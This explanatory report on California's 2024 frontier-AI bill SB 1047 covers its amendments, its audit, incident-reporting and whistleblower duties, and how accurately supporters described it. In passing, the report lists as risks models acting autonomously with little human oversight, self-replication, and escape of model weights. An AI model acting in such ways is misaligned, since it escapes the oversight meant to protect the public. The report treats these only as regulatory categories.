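# Overstated claims by supporters of California's SB 1047

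## SB 1047 and the people who argued for it

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at a given time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

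Under the final version, a company that trained a very large model would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test the model for dangerous abilities, and take reasonable care to prevent disaster. *Reasonable care* is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It is the usual standard in *negligence* law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

Supporters repeatedly said that the bill would turn AI companies' *voluntary commitments* into law, that it restated the reasonable care companies already owed, and that it would be easy to comply with. The voluntary commitments were safety promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Whether each description was accurate depends on the bill's wording at the time, which changed a good deal between February and August.

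### Whom the bill covered, and for what harms

Nearly every duty in the bill depended on the definition of a *covered model*. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined it as a model whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A model that passed the operations threshold but cost $90 million to train was not covered. *Fine-tuning* a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency was to reset the operations thresholds each year. It could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation.

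In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold and described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." So the burden that supporters talked about would at first have fallen on a few very rich companies.

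A *developer* was whoever did the training, or the fine-tuning above the thresholds. A startup that built an app on someone else's model was not a developer, and neither was a user. The developer was also responsible for *derivatives*, meaning copies of the model, including some that other people had modified. Under the June wording, that responsibility lasted until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing as the original training, although a model's behaviour can begin to shift after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee was not sure that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications.

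The harms had to be enormous. A *critical harm* was one that a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled", and the final text listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
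- other harms of comparable gravity

The Legislature never specified how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. It also did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs.

The bill centred on the *safety and security protocol*, the developer's written safety plan. A developer had to adopt it before training began, follow it as written, review it every year and publish it, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The plan had to include a testing procedure, the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell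 whether the company had complied. Regardless of the plan, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits, signed statements of compliance and incident reports within 72 hours. It protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters check their customers' identities, and laid the groundwork for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

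### How the text changed

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August. These dates matter for judging what supporters said.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction | A "positive safety determination"; a new Frontier Model Division |
| 18–20 June | Assembly committee text | No exemption for models that developers certify as harmless; compulsory audits from 2028 |
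| 3 July | Text in print until 19 August | "Reasonable assurance" of safety; certification under penalty of perjury |
| 15–22 August | Wiener's amendments | "Reasonable care"; no Division and no perjury clause |
| 28–29 August | Final text passes both houses | Compulsory yearly audits from 2026 |
| 29 September | Veto | The bill fails |

The safety standard went from testing that could rule out dangerous abilities, to "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, to reasonable care. At first, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", which JD Supra, a legal commentary site, explained as testing a model enough to reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability". Models without one faced further requirements, including a shutdown capability and a yearly certification, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). By June the bill instead had a "limited duty exemption" that developers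 could claim for themselves before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train it until they knew. The committee also found the exemption confusing and removed it, so every developer of a covered model then had to write a plan and assess the risks.

Outside audits went from optional to compulsory. The June text required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final text replaced that with a yearly audit starting in 2026.

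The bill originally placed the Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. In June the committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. In August Wiener removed the Division, gave its main jobs to the agency and enlarged the Board to nine members.

The August amendments narrowed enforcement by letting the Attorney General collect civil penalties from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

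The committee mostly toughened the bill in June, and Wiener mostly softened it in August after complaints from industry. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the bill switched to reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so his account is a friendly one. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, is compatible with it, and says the switch probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but gave more legal certainty.

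The bill passed by wide margins: Wiener's office announced votes of 29–9 in the Senate and, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, 49–15 in the Assembly, though other published counts differ by a vote. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill mainly because it sorted models by size and cost. He argued that small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic uses of a large system, which suggests he did not consider it light-touch. He agreed with Wiener on the need to act before a catastrophe. He later convened an expert working group on frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's follow-up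 bill.

### Who spoke for it

Wiener wrote the bill and was its main public advocate. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors. Three outside organisations sponsored the bill. In Sacramento, a sponsor is a group that backs a bill from the start, often helps draft it, and campaigns for its passage.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calvin was its senior policy counsel, and he opened his August overview by calling SB 1047 "light-touch, common-sense legislation". Sunny Gandhi (2024), vice president of political affairs at the youth-led advocacy group Encode Justice, rejected the idea that the debate was between those who protect innovation and those who regulate it away in *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that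 AI regulation will hurt*. Economic Security California Action had a different concern. Its director, Teri Olle, wanted to hold Big Tech to account for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", which is a reason to want a strong bill more than a modest one.

The best-known outside backers were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Bengio published an op-ed for the bill in *Fortune* on the day of the final Senate vote. In a statement for *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office on final passage, Hinton called the approach "very sensible" and said he wanted "legislation with real teeth". In the same release, Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure". Both descriptions can be true, since a law can require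 little of careful companies and still punish reckless ones, but they give different impressions of how strict the bill was, and speakers tended to pick the one that suited the audience.

Other supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board and more than 120 Hollywood figures. Most of them matter little here, because an actor who signs a letter is not making a claim about audit rules.

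The Assembly privacy committee matters more because it was a legislative body, not a campaigner, yet it argued plainly for the bill in its June analysis. The committee wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", that the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement", and that all this was "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry. These are early versions of two of the supporters' three claims. When the committee made them, the bill still required reasonable assurance, and compulsory audits were about to be added.

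### How to grade a claim

Most published checks on the debate examined claims by the bill's opponents. In late September 2024 Brookings examined four misrepresentations, all from opponents. Critics had said that developers would have to prove their models safe, that honest mistakes could mean prison for perjury, that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), and that the bill applied to startups and academics. Brookings conceded that the shutdown rule's earlier wording was ambiguous. In June the Assembly committee had also offered to "set the record straight" about critics' claims. Critics had made many claims that needed correcting. For example, the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software.

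Neither document examined supporters' claims as critically. Brookings even adopted one of them in passing. It argued that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill "largely clarifies what reasonable care means for frontier development" and does not create new compliance standards. But its next sentence listed the bill's requirements for yearly outside audits, a published safety plan and a "kill switch".

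A fair check of a supporter's claim requires at least the speaker's exact words, the date, and the version of the bill then in print. The date matters because the bill's standard changed. Someone who said in late July that the bill required only reasonable care was wrong, because the text then required reasonable assurance. In September, the same statement was correct about the standard, though it may have left out other things.

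Saying that the bill "codifies" the companies' commitments can mean that its core duties resemble promises the companies had made, or that it required nothing further of them. The first reading is much easier to defend. A claim is accurate if it holds on the reading an ordinary listener would take from it, overstated if it holds only on some weaker reading, and false if the bill's text contradicts it on every fair reading. Hedges count in the speaker's favour, so Brookings deserves credit for "largely". Claims about what the bill required can be checked against its text, but claims about cost are harder to settle because no developer ever had to comply, so there are only estimates.

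In the release on final passage, Senator Scott Wiener's office promised "first-in-the-nation safeguards". The claim is accurate as worded, because the sentence goes on to specify attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. A claim that SB 1047 was the nation's first AI law would have been false. Colorado had already enacted an AI law that year, SB 205, which the law firm Foley (2024) described as widely considered the country's first comprehensive AI legislation, but that law was about consumer protection.

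The blunter phrases in this debate need the same treatment. The claims that the bill "merely codified" existing promises and that compliance would be "trivially cheap" may be other people's paraphrases of what supporters said. On final passage, Wiener said that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", without "merely". The committee's phrase "not onerous" is considerably weaker than "trivially cheap". Refuting the blunt version of a claim proves little about a person who used the mild one. A verdict must therefore rest on words that a supporter demonstrably used, and must note where no prominent supporter used the strongest form.

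## What the bill's audit, certification and reporting rules required

Section 22603 of the final text contained most of a developer's duties, roughly in the order a company would have met them, starting with those before training, then those before release, and then the yearly ones. Other sections covered companies that rent out computing power and employees who report problems. New California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the training rules would have applied from the start of 2025 and the audits from the start of 2026.

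### Before training

The first requirement was for developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. The protections had to match the risks, including the risk from *advanced persistent threats*. The bill defined these as highly skilled and well-funded adversaries who combine several kinds of attack, including physical intrusion and deception, to get inside an organisation's computer systems and stay there. State-backed hacking groups are the usual example. Few companies can be certain of keeping such groups out, but the bill required only reasonable protections. The word "reasonable" was a late addition to this clause, and is missing from the 3 July version in *Bill Text* on LegiScan, a website that tracks state bills.

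The developer also had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a company could build a shutdown switch into the hardware that trains or runs the model, rather than into the model itself. Before using the switch, the developer had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model.

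The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, for which the final text listed nine required elements. Besides the testing procedure and the shutdown conditions, the protocol had to describe how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model and for its possible use in building another dangerous one, and how the company could change the protocol. Outsiders had to be able to check whether the company complied with its protocol, and an outside auditor would later do so. A promise of "rigorous testing" would therefore presumably have been too vague, but a promise to run a named set of tests on every new version, and to add specified safeguards above a specified score, would have had a good chance of passing.

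Within those limits the developer chose the content. The bill's sponsors stressed in *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, their walkthrough of the August text, that it prescribed no particular way to secure a model or shut one down. Developers had to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from federal standards bodies and the state, but did not have to adopt it. An empty plan would still have broken the rules. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long and favourable reading of the August text, the blogger thezvi joked that Meta could write a protocol in which it laughed at safety and promised to go on laughing. That would have met the bill's definition of a protocol but failed its list of required contents. The plan's protections also had to meet the duty of reasonable care, so a company that followed a weak plan would still have broken the law.

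The developer had to designate senior staff to make sure employees followed the protocol. It also had to send the published, redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. Because it had to publish that copy before training, outsiders would have had some notice that a company was about to train a very large model, which thezvi counted among the bill's benefits. If the developer later made a material change to the protocol, it had 30 days to publish the new version.

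### Before release

The next group of duties applied before any commercial or public release of a model, and before any use of it other than training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A lab whose engineers used an unreleased model to write ordinary company software would therefore have had to meet them.

The exception for evaluation fixed a defect in the July text, which required an assessment before a developer used the model at all. Read literally, this requirement was impossible to meet, because assessing a model requires using it.

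At this point the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk applied throughout, but no state agency had to approve the decision to release.

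The developer also had to record its specific tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Earlier drafts had required that detail in the protocol, before training. Calvin said the requirement moved because testing is iterative, so a company may not be able to specify its tests before the model exists.

In his short summary, thezvi, a supporter, made the bill sound stricter than it was. He wrote that developers must "publish the results of your safety tests", and later that "we also get to examine and replicate" them. The word "replicate" may give the impression that the public would see the tests. The final text required developers to record and keep this material, but not to publish it. They had to publish two documents, the protocol and the audit report, both with redactions, and test results would have reached the public only if they appeared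 there. thezvi describes the duty correctly in his clause-by-clause reading further down the same post.

### The yearly audit

Every year the developer had to review its protocol and re-evaluate all its safeguards. From 1 January 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor each year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". The audit covered all of section 22603, including cybersecurity, the protocol, testing, published documents and reports to the state.

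The auditor was entitled to see unredacted material wherever the job required it. Calvin expected this to have a useful side effect, since someone outside the company would be able to tell whether it was using redactions properly. The audit report had to contain four things:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any instances of non-compliance that the auditor had found, with recommendations for improvement
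- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real power
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer had to publish the report and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could demand the full report. The developer could make redactions only on the grounds allowed for the protocol. The bill forbade auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations.

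The bill set no pass mark for audits. It required auditors to record any violations they found, but gave them no power to take the model off the market or hold back the next one. The pressure on the developer would have come from publication of the audit report and from any action the Attorney General took.

The bill did not specify whether the auditor had to examine the model itself or only the developer's paperwork. The four required contents of the audit report are mostly about process: steps, controls and responsible staff. But the section under audit also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it is hard to see how an auditor could confirm compliance with that rule without judging the risk.

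By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue binding rules to secure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The rules had to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing AI models. Audits would have begun a year before the rules were due, so the first auditors might have had no firmer guidance than "best practices for auditors". The audit clause also mistakenly cites subdivision (d) of the agency's instructions, which covers computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which covers the audit rules. A court would probably have read the clause as referring to (e).

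The Legislature reached this arrangement in several steps. In early June the bill called for developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", and directed the state to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. The Assembly committee then added a requirement for an auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028. This certificate was close to a licence, although a private firm would have issued it. The committee maintained that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was literally correct, but the state would have decided which firms could issue the certificate.

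By the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), that version was in print only from 20 June to 3 July. The July text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit from 2028, with the same four contents as in the final text. In August the starting date moved from 2028 to 2026. The successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the news organisation's database of state bills, show the change.

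Wiener's August amendments mostly softened the bill, but they made the audit requirement stricter. Companies would have faced the audit two years sooner, under binding rules and with a published report. Calvin's overview of the amendments described the new rules and the publication requirement but left out the earlier start, a significant omission for companies trying to work out what the bill would require of them and when.

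### The statement of compliance

Besides the outside audit, the developer had to send the Attorney General its own *statement of compliance*, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first was due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first use for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. After that, the developer had to file one every year for as long as the model, or any derivative under its control, remained in commercial or public use. A modified copy needed no separate statement at launch if the developer had already filed one for the original.

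It had to include at least:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the assessment before release
- an assessment of the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent such harms
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and contact details for any third parties relied on

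The second item is unusual because it would have required a senior executive to state in writing, every year, how the company's own safety plan might fall short. The third would have made it difficult to sign without reviewing anything, because the executive would have had to list what he or she had reviewed.

Until August, this document was a "certification under penalty of perjury" that went to the Frontier Model Division. An officer who knowingly lied in it would have committed a crime under the bill's own terms. Wiener's amendments renamed the document and removed the perjury clause, which reduced the signatory's personal risk. They also dropped the July text's requirement that developers attach their latest audit report, but left the document's three required contents largely unchanged.

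The sponsors correctly wrote in their walkthrough that the amended bill contained no criminal penalties. Calvin added that the renamed statements "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", so an executive who lied in one might still have broken a general law, though no longer one specific to AI developers.

Under the July text, the Division had to review the certifications every year and publish a summary of its findings. The August changes removed that duty and gave the Attorney General no equivalent one, so nobody was required to read the statement. The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law once the Attorney General had them, but not the statement. A journalist might therefore have been able to request a copy of the statement, subject to that law's general exceptions.

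### Incident reports within 72 hours

A developer had to report every safety incident that affected its model, or a derivative under its control, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An event counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through one of four routes:

- the model autonomously doing something that no user had asked for
- theft, leak, malicious use or escape of the *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorised access to them
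- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The definition would usually have excluded failed break-ins and the theft of weights that anyone could already download, since such a theft would add little to the risk. The developer would have made the first judgement about whether the risk had demonstrably risen, so a company reluctant to report could have tried to argue that it had not. That argument would have been awkward if the company's own assessment before release had found dangerous abilities.

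The reporting period began when the developer learned of the incident or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Because of the second trigger, a company could not postpone the deadline by waiting for a complete investigation. The sponsors mentioned only the first trigger in their walkthrough.

thezvi pointed out that 72 hours is also a standard deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents. He went wrong on a more important point. He took the definition to mean that the event "was the fault of the developer failing to take reasonable care". The definition contains no element of fault. If foreign intelligence officers had stolen the weights from a company with excellent security, the company would still have had to report the theft. On thezvi's reading, developers could have kept quiet about precisely the incidents that they had done their best to prevent,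 and the state would have had much less warning.

The final text did not specify what a report had to contain. It also dropped the July version's requirement that the Frontier Model Division publish anonymised incident reports, which other labs might have learned from.

### Records, computing providers and whistleblowers

The developer had to keep the full protocol with the dates of all revisions, the test records and the full audit reports for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. For a commercial product, that means five years after withdrawal. It is harder to say when a model with published weights stops being "available", since copies may circulate indefinitely.

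A separate section, 22604, applied to operators of *computing clusters*, the warehouse-sized groups of connected machines on which companies train large models. To meet the definition, a cluster needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, it would take about eleven and a half days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model eligible for coverage. In practice, clusters train models at less than their theoretical maximum speed, so the smallest qualifying cluster would have needed longer.

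The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. They resemble the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. The operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times
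- be able to shut down the machines running the customer's models

The operator had to keep records for seven years and give the Attorney General "appropriate records" on request. It did not have to notify the state whenever a customer started a large training run. Corporate customers could supply company contact details instead of an individual's.

Finally, a developer could not stop employees from reporting certain concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection covered reports of violations of section 22603. It also covered reports about any model that an employee had reasonable cause to think posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply and the company had broken no law. For these rules, employees included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers.

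The developer also had to run an internal channel through which staff could anonymously report a good-faith belief that the company had broken the law, made misleading statements about its protocol or failed to disclose known risks to employees. At least once a month, the developer had to update the person who made the report on the investigation and on what the company had done. It had to keep reports and responses for seven years and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the reports did not implicate. Contractors' staff could use the channel too. The July version of the bill required contractors to set up their own channels, but the August amendments let them rely on the developer's. The developer had to tell employees about these rights through permanent workplace notices or in writing once a year.

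### A calendar for one lab

An invented company, Larkspur, illustrates how these duties would have worked together. Larkspur rents a cluster and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. This exceeds both thresholds, so the model is covered. The table assumes that Newsom signed the bill and that the final text never changed.

| Date | Event | What the bill required |
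|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026 | Larkspur prepares to train | Security and shutdown ability in place; protocol adopted and published in redacted form; senior staff in charge |
| 1 March 2026 | Training starts | Customer checks by the cluster's operator |
| July–August 2026 | Larkspur tests the model | Risk assessment; test records that others could replicate |
| 1 September 2026 | Release | Safeguards and traceability in place; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
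| 1 October 2026 | Thirty days after release | First statement of compliance |
| By 31 December 2026 | End of the first audit year | Outside auditor hired; redacted report published once complete |
| 1 January 2027 | State deadline | Binding rules for auditors |
| 12 February 2027, 3 p.m. | Three days after Larkspur discovers a theft | Incident report to the Attorney General |
| By 1 March 2027 | A year after training began | Yearly review of the protocol |
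| 31 March 2027 | Thirty days after Larkspur revises the protocol | New redacted version published and sent to the Attorney General |
| 1 October 2027 | A year after the first statement | Second statement of compliance |
| By 31 December 2027 | End of the second audit year | Second audit, under the state's rules |

Some of these dates involve interpretation. The bill required an audit "annually" but didn't set a day for it or a deadline for the finished report. The table therefore uses calendar years for audits and anniversaries for the rest.

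The theft shows why it matters when the 72 hours start. Thieves copy the weights on Saturday 6 February. On Monday a security engineer notices an odd transfer of data, which could have an innocent explanation. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, Larkspur learns from its logs that the complete weights went to an unknown server. Its assessment in August had found that the model could give serious help with attacks on power grids, so the company now has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred. Its report is due at 3 p.m. on Friday. Outside investigators confirm the theft on Thursday, and if Larkspur started counting only then, it could file up to two days late.

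Suppose also that in January an employee had used the anonymous channel to warn that an old server still had access to the weights. Larkspur would have had to update the employee within a month, show the warning to its directors within the quarter, and keep its response on file for seven years. That record would have made it hard to claim later that nobody had known. The shutdown duty would have been little use against the thieves, because it covered only copies that Larkspur controlled.

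### The campaign's "self-assessments"

The campaign for the bill described the rules much more simply on its website. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, it said developers had "to conduct self-assessments" and adopt precautions. It mentioned safety protocols, safeguards, incident reports and continued monitoring of compliance, but not any audit.

That summary of the final text is misleading. "Self-assessment" correctly describes one duty, since developers had to assess their own models before release. But it suggests that nobody else checked the companies, when the bill also required an outside audit every year and publication of the findings.

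The page seems to describe an older draft, however. It describes developers disclosing their precautions to the Department of Technology, which lost its role in June when the Assembly committee moved the Frontier Model Division. It also describes most of the duties as applying only to models "self-assessed to be risky", which matches the limited duty exemption that the committee abolished at the same time. "Self-assessments" was accurate for the text before those changes. It became incomplete on 20 June, when compulsory audits first appeared in print, although they were not due to begin until 2028, and it was seriously out of date by late August.

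The campaign does not appear to have been hiding the audit requirement. Calvin's overview of the August amendments, on the same website, has a separate heading for auditing. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists the third-party audit, its publication, the yearly statement of compliance and the 72-hour reports, each under its clause number. Leaving an old page uncorrected was careless, but less serious than concealing a requirement. Anyone who followed the link to the walkthrough in August would have found the audit there.

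The walkthrough is a fair summary, with some gaps and mistakes. The sponsors left out how often audits had to happen, when they would start, the five-year retention rule and the internal channel for whistleblowers. They wrote that only developers and cluster operators had obligations, apart from a rule against retaliation by contractors, but the bill also placed duties on auditors. They also assured readers that computing providers would not have to give customer records to the Attorney General, but the final text required providers to supply "appropriate records of actions taken under this section", and those actions included collecting a customer's identity and payment details.

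## The claim that the bill only codified voluntary commitments

On 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He and the bill's sponsors had by then spent three months comparing the bill with the companies' promises, mostly in more careful words. His August statement described the whole bill, while nearly all the earlier ones concerned one part of it: testing models for catastrophic risk and dealing with what the tests found.

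### From "substantially meet" to "codifies"

The earliest version of the claim was about what companies already did, not what they had promised. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published on 20 May, Wiener wrote that many companies already tested for catastrophic abilities, and that "the testing being done today would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047". He also made clear that the bill required more than testing, listing duties such as being able to shut a model down and checking the identity of large cloud customers.

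The claim was doubtful even about testing. Under the 5 June text, as reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer's plan had to name tests and results that would give reasonable assurance that the model "will not come close to possessing a hazardous capability". The assurance had to include a margin for safety and for later modifications. Wiener offered no evidence that any company's testing met this demanding standard.

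In Wiener's favour, testing was more central to the spring drafts than to later versions, because the spring drafts contained the limited duty exemption. Wiener told readers that a developer whose tests showed no sign of extremely hazardous abilities would be "in the clear". That stopped being true when the committee removed the exemption in June.

When the committee itself compared the bill with what developers claimed to be doing already, it covered only risk assessments. Its analysis also quotes a coalition of labs, startups and other groups, including The Future Society, which described the bill as "building on" the White House commitments, implying that the bill added something to them.

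On 1 July Wiener answered two investment firms that opposed the bill, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he wrote that the large labs "have already publicly committed to perform this safety testing". He added that the bill would make "these and other important safety requirements a matter of law". Later in the same sentence, he used "merely" to describe the voluntary commitments, not the bill.

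His next version of the claim came in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent on 11 August to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had criticised the bill. He summarised the developers' duties as testing for catastrophic abilities and taking reasonable steps to mitigate any they found. He wrote that these requirements "comport with" promises the biggest developers had made in Washington and Seoul. That phrase means only that the requirements and promises are consistent. He later called the testing requirement "the heart of SB 1047", which allows that the bill had other provisions.

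Later in August, Gandhi replied to Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*. He described the bill as requiring reasonable care in testing and reasonable precautions before release, and called these "things that many of the top labs have already agreed to do" under the White House commitments. "Many of the top labs" is cautious wording, but the White House commitments were not quite the right document to cite. They include a clear promise to test but only vague promises about how to respond to bad results. The commitments made in Seoul were clearer about acting on bad results.

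OpenAI had signed both sets of commitments, yet it opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Its opposition is poor evidence about whether the bill went beyond those commitments, because the company's main argument was that Congress should regulate AI safety, not the states. Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* quotes Wiener's reply, in which he accused OpenAI of raising that argument "instead of criticizing what the bill actually does".

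The strongest wording came a week later, on 28 August, when Senator Scott Wiener's office published the "codifies commitments" statement. The office repeated it the next day, after the Senate's final vote. Both times, the office also described testing, "common-sense guardrails", CalCompute and whistleblower protections, but did not mention the bill's yearly audit, signed statement or incident reports.

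Wiener thus made a broader claim after the bill's audit rule became stricter. The bill did not require an outside audit when he wrote "substantially meet" in May, but it required one every year when he said "codifies" in August.

### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies made the original commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signer on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

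The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. Those that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The text doesn't make clear whether "current" means July 2023 or changes with each new release. If it means July 2023, almost any model large enough for SB 1047 would have qualified. If it changes, a company could train a model covered by SB 1047 that was less powerful than the leading models, and those commitments wouldn't apply to it.

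Four of the eight commitments bear closely on SB 1047:

- *Red-teaming*, which means attacking or misusing a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself.
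- Security for unreleased model weights. Companies would limit access to staff who needed it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store the weights in a suitably secure environment.
- Information sharing. Companies would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- Public reports on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing and the model's important limitations.

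The other four commitments have little or no counterpart in the bill. They concern rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on social risks such as bias, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. The Legislature was considering labels in separate bills that year, two of which Wiener listed for Lofgren. So SB 1047 codified at most some of the White House commitments. Wiener's wording is consistent with that, since he said "commitments" rather than "the commitments".

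The red-teaming promise closely matches the bill's list of critical harms. Both include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and the companies' promise to examine self-replication and control of physical systems covers models that might cause harm with little human oversight. But the White House text sets no consequence for failing a test. Its introduction describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but none of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model it finds to be dangerous. A company could have tested a model, found that it gave serious help with a biological weapon, published a report that left out the sensitive details, and released the model without breaking any specific promise.

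The text also partly supports Wiener. The companies intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Everyone who signed knew that the promises might become law. But regulations can cover the same issues without imposing the same duties, and nothing in the text suggests yearly audits or deadlines for reporting incidents.

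### What they added in Seoul

The second set of promises came from an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after Wiener published his open letter. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that sixteen organisations signed. Nine of them, the original seven plus Cohere and IBM, had already made the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

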